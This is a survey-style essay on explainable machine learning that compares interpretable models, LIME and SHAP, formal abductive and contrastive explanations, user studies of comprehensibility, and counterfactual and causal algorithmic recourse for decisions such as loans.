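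Later comparisons partly support the claim about accuracy. Garouani and colleagues describe a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which black boxes were more accurate by only a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven tabular datasets, with 1 being perfect. On five of them, the best black box beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree by only 0.015 to 0.042. On the other two, the gaps were 0.098 and 0.190. Rudin would object that these comparisons use fixed datasets, so nobody could improve the data after reading the model. The objection is fair for data-science projects, but it does not show that the larger gaps would close.

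Jacovi and Goldberg object that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify. Researchers once treated attention weights, which indicate how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. The objection matters little for three rules that a judge can apply by hand, but more for models such as XNNTab, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable.

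Interpretable models also have practical drawbacks. Rudin concedes that they take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies charging for each prediction could lose their profits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. Rudin answers that, where the stakes are high, the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model. But this does not help someone who has to explain a decision that a black box has already made, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives as a reason to value post-hoc methods in legal proceedings.

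The claim that every separate explanation must be wrong is also too broad, because it applies only to a surrogate that tries to reproduce the whole model. A statement about part of the model's behaviour, such as "this model accepts everyone who has a guarantor", can be exactly true.

### How LIME and SHAP perform

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could hide a model's bias from both methods. They took classifiers that decided only by race or, on a German credit dataset, only by gender, and built disguised versions whose explanations looked innocent. The table gives the share of held-out records for which the method ranked an irrelevant or harmless feature first, instead of the one that determined the decision.

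| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased classifiers on every held-out record. Those built to fool SHAP did so on 75% to 91% of records. Both methods can be fooled because they test a model on artificial inputs, which the model can treat differently from real people. A regulator therefore cannot rely on LIME or SHAP scores to rule out discrimination. The experiment does not show that the scores are wrong for models that were not designed to fool these methods.

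For ordinary models, the results depend heavily on the test. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) used LIME's linear model to estimate how much a feature would have to change to flip the prediction, and compared the estimate with the true tipping point. LIME's fidelity on this test was as low as 12%. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) applied LIME's explanations as rules to test data from three credit datasets, with false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Both tests are demanding, since LIME's inventors promised only a good fit close to one input. But they are relevant to a credit applicant who reads LIME's scores as advice on what to change, or as the bank's general policy.

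Other researchers check whether the features with high scores are the ones that affect the model's output. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) did this for house prices and wine quality, and *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) did it in three benchmark settings. Both included random scores for comparison.

| Test | LIME | SHAP | Random scores |
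|---|---|---|---|
| *Metamorphic Testing*, house prices | 0.71 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| *Metamorphic Testing*, wine quality | 0.31 | 0.29 | about 0 |
| *Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, first setting | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| *Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, second setting | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| *Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, third setting | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

LIME and SHAP thus give real information about ordinary models, though sometimes not much. The random column matters because a faithfulness of 0.62 is only slightly higher than the 0.56 that random scores reach.

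Some tests barely distinguish between explanation methods. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed the highest-scoring features and measured the effect on the predictions. For XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, the result was about 0.62 for both explanation methods, whether the test removed three features or 82. A method can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME had low faithfulness but was the most robust of three methods, while a common version of SHAP was the least robust.

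Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that the problem is deeper than any particular algorithm. An explanation can be true and still tell its reader nothing new, so they ask what a reader learns from it. Suppose an applicant knows only that the bank's model is some decision tree. The prediction already rules out every tree that would have given a different output. The explanation then rules out the trees that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

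Rad(trees left after the explanation) < Rad(trees left after the prediction),

where Rad is Rademacher complexity, roughly a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. They proved that SHAP scores fail this condition for decision trees in general, as counterfactuals do for smooth functions in general. SHAP scores become informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, and counterfactuals if the reader knows that there is a limit to how fast the output can change.

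These results concern what an explanation guarantees when the reader knows almost nothing about the model. Trained models may be simpler than the theory assumes, which could be why LIME and SHAP beat random scores in experiments. But an applicant cannot count on a model being this simple unless the developer discloses it. Günther and colleagues doubt that such explanations, in their current form, would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

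### The logic-based critique of SHAP

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) criticise the definition of SHAP scores, so their objection would stand even if programs computed the scores exactly. One of their examples is a model with two features, f1 and f2, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever f1 = 1. When f1 = 0, it outputs 3/2 if f2 = 1 and −1/2 if f2 = 0.

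For the input (1,1), the output is 1, and f1 = 1 alone guarantees this output. SHAP starts from the average of the four possible outputs, which is 3/4. Revealing f1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, so f1 contributes +1/4. Revealing f2 first raises the expected output to 5/4, and revealing f1 then lowers it to 1, so f1 contributes −1/4. These two contributions cancel, so f1 scores 0. f2 scores 1/4, although changing it could not have altered the output.

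A defender of SHAP could answer that the scores are correct for what they measure. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for this input among the features, and f2 does affect that average. But the example shows that this differs from measuring which features determined the decision, so someone who reads a score of 0 as "this feature did not matter" will be wrong.

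To see how often the difference matters, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their own tool, nuSHAP. Both use Shapley values, but nuSHAP gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 if not. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. The researchers ran both tools on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images of handwritten digits. They measured how far the two rankings of the top five features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on the dataset with the most overlap, below 0.45 on eight of the eleven datasets, and 0.00 on the digits.

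Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" in these results, which is too strong for the datasets with high overlap. The comparison also uses their own definition of importance as the standard. It shows that the two definitions often rank features differently, but the argument for preferring theirs depends on examples like the one above.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The strictest way to put faithfulness first is to accept only explanations that a program can prove. Researchers call this formal explanation. Let κ be a classifier, 𝔽 the set of possible inputs, v the input to explain, vᵢ the value of its feature i, and c = κ(v) the prediction.

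An abductive explanation answers the question "why?". It is a smallest set X of features such that

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

In words, these values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation answers "why not something else?". It is a smallest set Y of features such that

for some x in 𝔽: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

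Changing only these features can change the prediction. Unlike a counterfactual, a contrastive explanation does not give the new values that would change it. "Smallest" means that removing any feature from the set would break the condition, so one abductive explanation may still be longer than another.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) illustrates the definition with the classifier "f1 or f2", which outputs 1 if either feature is 1. It could represent a bank's rule of accepting anyone with a long credit history or a guarantor.

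| Input (f1, f2) | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | {f1=1} and {f2=1} | {f1, f2} |
| (1,0) | 1 | {f1=1} | {f1} |
| (0,0) | 0 | {f1=0, f2=0} | {f1} and {f2} |

For (1,1), either value alone guarantees the output, so there are two abductive explanations. Both features must change to change the output, so the only contrastive explanation contains both. For (0,0), the output stays 0 only if both values stay 0, so the only abductive explanation contains both. Changing either feature changes the output, so there are two contrastive explanations.

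Every abductive explanation in the table shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same input. If the two had no feature in common, one could change the prediction by altering only the contrastive features while the abductive ones stayed fixed, so the abductive explanation would not guarantee the prediction. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore compute all the explanations of the other kind without querying the model again.

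A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver (a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample) checks whether the remaining values still guarantee the prediction. If they do not, the procedure puts the feature back. For (1,1), trying f1 first leaves {f2=1}, and trying f2 first leaves {f1=1}.

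### What the guarantee costs

Checking whether a set of feature values guarantees a prediction can take a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs. Solvers avoid trying them one by one, but Cooper and Amgoud note that the check is co-NP-complete in general, so no algorithm can always do it quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

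The difficulty depends on the model. Létoffé and colleagues report that fast algorithms exist for several families of classifier, including decision trees. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) report in *EXPLAINER* that solvers can also handle many tree-based models of moderate size. They designed a language in which users specify the kind of explanation they want, because no single kind suits every user or application.

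Neural networks are much harder to explain this way. The procedure above needs one solver query per feature, and an image has a feature for every pixel. To compare how methods cope with larger images, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) used networks with only two hidden layers of 50 units, because bigger networks caused too many time-outs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handled networks with tens of millions of parameters, but these were trained specifically to make verification easier, and each image still took about an hour.

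Researchers have made progress by relaxing the task or choosing a convenient model. *FAME* (2026) produced abductive explanations for a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, on small colour photographs. Exact methods cannot handle that network, so FAME uses bounds on its outputs instead. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers models that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which takes a single feature as input. That structure sharply reduces the number of solver queries, but verification still does not scale to state-of-the-art models.

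An explanation guaranteed to hold for every input often needs many features. Yu and colleagues explain why a classifier predicted an income of at least 50,000 for a married man with a high-school education who works in sales. Their simplified example has six features, and the only abductive explanation lists four: education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Each of the four is also a contrastive explanation on its own.

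In other cases, there are too many explanations to read. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 of them form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 explanations. All are correct, and the definition provides no basis for choosing which to show the applicant.

**Impossible inputs.** Both definitions cover every input in 𝔽, including impossible ones. In the income example, the solver includes the man's marital status even though the explanation already lists him as a husband, because the classifier would give a different answer for an unmarried husband. Yu and colleagues point out that counting impossible inputs makes abductive explanations longer than necessary, though still correct.

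The effect on contrastive explanations is worse. According to one, changing only the man's marital status could change the prediction. This is true of the classifier, but only because of its output for an unmarried husband, and no such person exists. Constraints can exclude these cases, provided the constraints are true.

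## The view that comprehensibility comes first

A bank could give a rejected applicant a file listing every weight in its neural network. The file would be perfectly faithful to the model, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about the rejection. People who put comprehensibility first conclude that an account its readers cannot follow is not yet an explanation, however faithful it is. This follows if explaining a model means making its output understandable to a human being, as Burkart and Huber (2020) write in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*. The argument also counts against provably correct explanations when a single applicant has 184,756 of them, which is too many to read.

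### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One finding is that people want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind, and the right answer depends on that alternative.

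Miller's example is a program that identifies arthropods from a simplified table of features. Suppose it labels an image "fly". According to the table, a user who expected a bee needs to know that the animal has no stinger and has two wings instead of four. A user who expected a beetle needs to know that it has five eyes instead of two. The animal also has six legs, but knowing that helps neither user. The formal contrastive explanations in the previous section do not depend on what the user expected, because a change to any other prediction counts.

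People also explain selectively, picking one or two causes from a great many, though cognitive biases influence the choice. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing its full causal history. Explaining is also social, and the listener can ask further questions. Miller adds that people find a statistical pattern unsatisfying as an explanation unless they also learn its cause.

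Most of this evidence concerns everyday explanations between people. It shows what users are likely to expect from a program, but not that meeting those expectations will help them understand a model. *SimXAI* (2026) tested the social aspect in 30 sessions where people questioned a model through a conversational system, using either its original dialogue component or an improved one. They gave 227 correct answers with the improved component and 138 with the original, and 80% preferred the improved one.

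### Michie's three grades of machine learning

Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation will help lay people. The computer scientist Donald Michie had proposed a way to settle such questions by experiment in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Michie's three grades:

- A weak machine learner improves its predictions by learning from data.
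- A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong one also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform measurably better than they could without its help.

A program that produces a thousand rules for predicting loan defaults is a strong learner, even if no loan officer can use the rules, while a network that predicts defaults well is a weak learner.

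*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns the highest grade into a measurement. One group of people studies examples of a task, and another studies the machine's explanation. Both groups then solve new cases without looking back at the material. The effect of the explanation is

E = (mean score with the explanation) − (mean score with examples only).

A machine can count as ultra-strong only if E is positive. E can also be negative. Ai (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that, in simple games, machine-learned rules that were too complex left people worse off than learning alone.

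Michie's criterion measures people's skill at the task, not their knowledge of the model. A bank could pair its network with a lesson that makes loan officers better at judging applicants but describes nothing the network does. Michie's ultra-strong learner avoids this problem because it teaches the rules it has learned. A post-hoc explanation of a black box does not teach the model's own rules, so it could pass Michie's test without being faithful to the model.

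### Simplifications that are strictly false

Making an explanation easy to learn usually means simplifying it. Some philosophers of science argue that a simplification can give real understanding even though it is strictly false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. This is not true of any real gas, yet the law helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. Hatherley and colleagues use this kind of argument to defend post-hoc explanations. By the same reasoning, a short tree that agrees with the bank's network on 93 of 100 applicants could give a better understanding of the network than an exact description too long to read.

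The objection is that physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, and can avoid using it there, but applicants who read the tree do not know whether they are among the seven for whom it is wrong. The tree may also be wrong about what they asked, which is the reason for the decision, if it tests marital status when the network uses family relationship. The ideal gas law ignores attraction between molecules, but this makes little difference to its explanation of why heating raises the pressure.

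Miller's finding that people select causes does not answer this objection, because selecting means leaving out some true causes, not adding false ones. The philosophers' argument is therefore strongest when the reader knows a simplification's limits, and a bank that shows a simplified tree should say when the tree is unreliable.

### How researchers measure comprehensibility

The easiest measure of comprehensibility is size, such as the number of nodes or leaves in a tree, or of conditions in a rule. A program can count these, so no participants are needed. But the count does not measure whether readers know the terms, and small differences in size may not matter. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) explained a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms to 340 people, using decision trees, tables of feature weights or a mixture of the two. They found no significant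 difference in how well people did between trees with two levels of tests and trees with three, or between tables with three weights and tables with six. But all of these explanations were small. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so the result does not show that people could cope with fifty leaves.

Rawshan and colleagues used two common tests of understanding. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they change a feature to obtain a different output. With the explanation in view, people predicted the mushroom classifier's output correctly 78.7% of the time from trees and 65.6% from weights, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to remember the explanation of the wine classifier, they predicted correctly 72.3% of the time from weights and 63.9% from trees. They succeeded in changing a wine's classification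 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Neither form was more comprehensible on every test, so a researcher who ran only one of them could have favored either form.

People can also predict a model's output without knowing the reason for it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The class depended on whether one stretch of the graph contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured overlay highlighted the important stretch. Among people with fully correct overlays, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 graphs correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words.

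Response time indicates how much effort an explanation takes, but a fast answer can be a careless one. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer simulation of their participants' reasoning, which suggested that people given trees often saved time in the counterfactual task by repeating a recent change, the least accurate strategy. Response time also falls with practice. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), people reviewing possible fraud and other risk cases became faster as they reviewed more cases, but no more accurate.

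**Ratings.** Researchers can also ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated their understanding and trust higher when a chart explaining a model came with text written by a language model. But these ratings measure how well people think they understand, and people can be wrong. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, people were asked whether they agreed that they could change their application to get the loan. SHAP scores raised their agreement from 3.97 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale, but their average on the two questions that tested this rose only from 0.49 correct answers to 0.55.

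Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding were least informative when the explanation was wrong. They shifted some of the overlays so that only part of the highlighted area was relevant. People who rated their understanding higher also tended to predict somewhat better when the overlays were fully correct, but this link mostly disappeared when the overlays were shifted. Even when only 55% of the highlighted area was relevant and predictions were close to guesswork, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

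### Experiments on simple and transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simpler or more transparent models help people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up amounts such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

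In the original experiment of 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even compared with those who saw no formula. People who saw the short formula did not follow the model more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model's estimates for typical apartments were better than theirs.

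The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than people who saw only its output, even though the formula showed how much the model added for each bathroom.

The researchers repeated the test in three further experiments:

| Setting | Participants | Did people who saw a formula correct the error less? |
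|---|---|---|
| Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 750 | Yes |
| People estimated every price before seeing the model | 1,000 | No |
| No message about the unusual rooms | 397 | Yes |
| A message pointed out the unusual rooms | 403 | No |

The last two rows are the two halves of one experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The results fit this account, since the harm disappeared when people had already considered the apartment or when a message drew their attention to it. Simple remedies, such as warning users about unusual cases, might therefore help. The participants were lay people using one kind of model, so experts might behave differently.

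These findings are compatible with John-Mathews's result that applicants did best with a readable points system. That experiment tested whether people knew how the system would respond to changes, and a short formula also helped with a similar task here. To notice that a model is wrong about an apartment, however, people have to look at the apartment as well as the model.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) also found that transparency had little effect on whether people used a model. In the experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals, and some of them saw graphs of how the model used each feature. Seeing the graphs did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the model, but letting them adjust its predictions did. Only 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the experiment could have missed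 a modest effect of transparency.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews with one of eight versions of SHAP-style scores or with no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. Explanations with fewer important features, which researchers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance.

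### False confidence

Critics of putting comprehensibility first worry that a clear explanation will make people confident in a model they ought to doubt. Three of the eight versions that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers see a risk that people will rely on the model too much, but their results do not show that this happened, since accuracy did not reliably fall. Clarity was not the obvious cause of the higher confidence, because the version people found clearest was not one of these three.

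Supporters can reply that false confidence is a reason to test understanding properly, not to value it less. Researchers who measure performance as well as satisfaction can detect explanations that people like but cannot use, and find useful ones that ratings would miss. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people whose explanations gave them something to act on made the fewest errors, but they were not significantly more satisfied than people with no explanation. The test has to include cases that the model gets wrong. If Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested only typical apartments, they would not have discovered that seeing the model's formula could make people worse at correcting a large error.

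Performance tests can also expose some unfaithful explanations. The people in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted the AI less well when the overlay highlighted the wrong part of the graph:

| Share of the highlighted area that was relevant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with fully correct overlays, many people did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. But people learned almost nothing from an overlay that was 70% correct, which counts against giving up much faithfulness for clarity. The difference between the 100% and 85% correct overlays was too uncertain to show whether small inaccuracies matter. A test with about 50 people per group can therefore miss a slightly unfaithful explanation, so developers still need to check faithfulness separately.

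## The view that actionability comes first

People who ask why a model made a decision usually need to decide what to do themselves. A rejected applicant wants to know how to get the loan, a developer wants to repair the model, and a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe the recommended dose. The strongest argument for ranking actionability first is that it explains why the other two properties, fidelity and simplicity, matter. An unfaithful explanation does harm because people act on it and the action fails, while an unreadable one is useless because nobody can act on it. The intended action also helps to settle how much fidelity and simplicity are enough. For example, an applicant who needs another £2,000 in savings doesn't need to know how the network treats other customers.

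### Applicants, developers and professionals

An applicant can try to get a different outcome by changing something about their own situation, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. For this, they need an explanation that identifies a change that would work and that they can make. To challenge the decision, they need the actual reason for it, even if that reason is something they cannot change, such as their age.

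A developer looks for faults that affect many inputs. Learning that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" gave its developers something to fix. A list of words that would change how it classified one message would have helped them much less.

A professional who receives a prediction has to accept or reject it, and usually cannot change the case. A doctor, for example, cannot change a patient's age to get a different dose. An explanation helps by giving the professional a reason to think the prediction is wrong, such as a drug interaction that the model did not account for.

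Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer-science teachers what they would do with different kinds of information, in interviews averaging 72 minutes. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock interface and described how they would use it. The researchers catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions from the transcripts. Participants most often mentioned material from sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines and state teaching standards, which they could compare with the system's output.

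Mansi and colleagues counted 270 actions in the outside world, such as consulting a pharmacist, and 200 interactions with the system. They also counted 2,190 "mental state actions", such as comparing the output with other knowledge. Including these makes sense for doctors, whose main task is judgement, but it makes actionability hard to distinguish from comprehensibility. One doctor's example of a mental state action was trusting the application more, which a misleading explanation can also cause. The interviews also cannot show whether the information would have improved anyone's decisions, because the cases were imaginary.

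*Beyond Satisfaction* measured performance instead. In its experiment, 189 people chose when hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten scenarios, seeing the best answer after each attempt, and then took a test of ten more without help. One group of 63 saw nothing else during practice. A second group also received a *placebic* explanation, which sounds like a reason but carries no new information, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group received an actionable explanation, for example that this person will live long and should file later to get higher monthly payments.

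| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

People with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those with placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also made smaller errors than people with no explanation, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.073), and they earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers (p = 0.036). The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

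"Actionable" has a broad meaning in this experiment, where the explanations were short lessons that helped people with later cases. The researchers wrote the lessons to match the calculator that produced the answers, so the experiment shows that content matters but not what happens when an actionable explanation is less faithful than another.

### The cheapest change

For an applicant who wants a different outcome, the usual explanation is a counterfactual, and finding one is an optimisation problem. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write it as a search for the input x that minimises

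dist(x, v), subject to h(x) ≠ h(v) and x ∈ P,

where v is the applicant's actual record, h is the classifier, dist measures how different two records are, and P is the set of plausible inputs.

Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income or savings and subtracts two for every year of age. An applicant is ten points short. To compare years with pounds, the program divides each change by that feature's range in the bank's records, which is 50 years for age, £80,000 for income and £50,000 for savings.

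| Change that gains ten points | Distance |
|---|---|
| Five years younger | 5/50 = 0.100 |
| £10,000 more income | 10/80 = 0.125 |
| £10,000 more savings | 10/50 = 0.200 |

The cheapest change is to become five years younger. This is true of the model and useless as advice. Neither the classifier nor the distance formula contains the fact that people do not get younger, so somebody has to add it. The knowledge that makes such advice usable takes several forms:

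- Some features are fixed, such as place of birth.
- Some move in only one direction. Age can rise but not fall.
- Some depend on others. Savings depend on income, and they take time to build up.

Once the program includes the rule that age cannot fall, it recommends £10,000 more income. An applicant who cannot get a raise might try saving instead. At £5,000 a year, saving £10,000 would take two years, but ageing two years would lower the applicant's score by four points. Each year adds five points for savings and subtracts two for age, so the applicant needs four years and £20,000, twice the amount in the counterfactual.

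The rule about age also has a drawback, because it removes age from the advice even though the applicant might want to challenge how the model treats age. A bank that offers only feasible changes can therefore leave the most objectionable part of its model out of its explanation.

### Why recourse needs causal knowledge

According to Karimi and colleagues, anyone who treats a counterfactual as a plan assumes that the differences between the applicant and the counterfactual are the actions to take, and that a larger difference always takes more effort. Both assumptions can fail when features affect each other.

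In their example, a bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which makes $200,000. A counterfactual would suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary, so that

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. For this applicant, U is $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance becomes $28,000, and the total reaches $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, whereas the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

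The equation for the balance is part of a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on others. The program first works out the applicant's U from their current record. It then sets the feature the applicant acts on to its new value and recalculates every feature that depends on it. To find recourse, the program searches for the set of actions that requires the least effort and changes the model's output once side effects are included.

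A counterfactual's advice can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi and colleagues imagine a team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. If the temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the predicted yield may not change. They prove that acting only on the features that differ between the original case and the counterfactual will, in general, produce the counterfactual if and only if those features do not affect any others.

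The equations are hard to obtain. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) notes that experts can often draw a diagram of which features affect which, but that assumptions about the form of the equations are generally untestable. One of its methods avoids the equations by estimating the effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. That estimate can be wrong for an individual, who may save much less than 30% of a raise. Causal recourse is more realistic than treating features as independent, but it cannot guarantee that the advice will work.

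### Stating the knowledge in REASONX

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, describe a tool that lets users write down what they know about the features and query a model under those conditions. The tool uses constraint logic programming, in which people state facts, rules and inequalities, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. REASONX works on a decision tree, which can be the model itself or a surrogate for a black box. A query runs as follows:

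1. The program turns each path through the tree into a list of linear inequalities, together with the class at the end of the path.
2. The user describes the applicant, F, and asks for a contrasting case, CE, that receives the other class.
3. The user adds constraints, such as CE.birthplace = F.birthplace or CE.age ≥ F.age.
4. The solver combines the paths that F could follow with those that CE could follow, and discards every combination that breaks a constraint.
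5. If the user wants the nearest case, the solver minimises the distance between F and CE within each remaining combination.
6. The user reads the answer, and can then add or withdraw constraints and ask again.

For example, suppose a tree refuses anyone for whom x₁ + x₂ < 5, and an applicant has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. If the user fixes x₁, the answer is x₂ ≥ 3, and the nearest case is x₂ = 3. If the user also leaves the applicant's x₂ unspecified, the same answer applies to everyone with x₁ = 2 whom the tree refuses.

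The 30% savings rule is a linear equation, so a user could write it as a constraint too. But REASONX would still count the extra savings as a change when it minimises distance, even though they follow from the raise without further effort. State and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest case is not always the easiest to reach.

An experiment on 100 census records compared REASONX with DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals for each input. REASONX used a surrogate tree with either three or five levels of tests. The table gives DiCE's results for five counterfactuals per record.

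| | DiCE | REASONX, three levels | REASONX, five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with an answer | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Distance to the nearest counterfactual, no constraints | 0.821 | 0.065 | 0.047 |
| The same, with race and sex fixed | 0.532 | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Seconds per record, with race and sex fixed | 1.682 | 0.051 | 0.261 |

REASONX found much closer cases and was usually faster, although the five-level tree took 2.1 seconds with another measure of distance. However, the distances are to cases where the surrogate tree changes its output, and the three-level tree agreed with the black box on only 92% of held-out records. A case just across the tree's boundary may therefore not change the black box's output. REASONX can estimate how often the black box agrees with an answer, but anyone advising an applicant should first run the recommended case through the black box.

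State and colleagues also compared the rules REASONX gives for the original prediction with those from ANCHORS, another rule-based explainer. When they required 95% confidence, the rules from REASONX's three-level tree had a precision of 97.9%, against 93.0% for ANCHORS. However, REASONX returned a rule for only 70% of the records, while ANCHORS returned one for all of them.

The tool currently suits developers better than applicants, because users have to write their queries in Python. A developer can ask, for instance, whether changing only race, sex or age would reverse a prediction. State and colleagues found that one decision tree depended on these features more than the surrogate of a stronger model did. They have not yet tested how easily users can express what they know as constraints.

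### Counterfactuals that hold for more than one case

A counterfactual usually describes a single point, and an applicant may never reach exactly that point. Someone who finally earns the recommended salary may have moved house or changed jobs in the meantime. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define a counterfactual that a program can prove for a whole region of inputs. It lists a set γ of features to change, with their new values yᵢ, and a set δ of features to keep at their present values vᵢ. All other features are free to vary. With κ as the classifier and c as the present prediction, the guarantee is that

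for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = yᵢ for all i in γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in δ, then κ(x) ≠ c.

Their example is the classifier "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". It could represent a bank that accepts anyone who has both a steady job and a deposit, or who has a guarantor. An applicant with only a steady job has two options. Saving a deposit will work if the applicant keeps the job. Finding a guarantor will work even if the applicant loses the job. An ordinary counterfactual would give the first option without mentioning that it depends on the job.

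To compute such an explanation, the program finds a contrastive explanation and a changed case in which the prediction is different. It then finds an abductive explanation of the changed case that includes all the changed features. The applicant has to keep the other features in that explanation as they are.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. It always finished, taking 2.1 seconds on average for combinations of decision trees and 0.3 seconds for neural networks. The explanations changed about two features on average, roughly as many as DiCE's, so the stronger guarantee did not require more changes.

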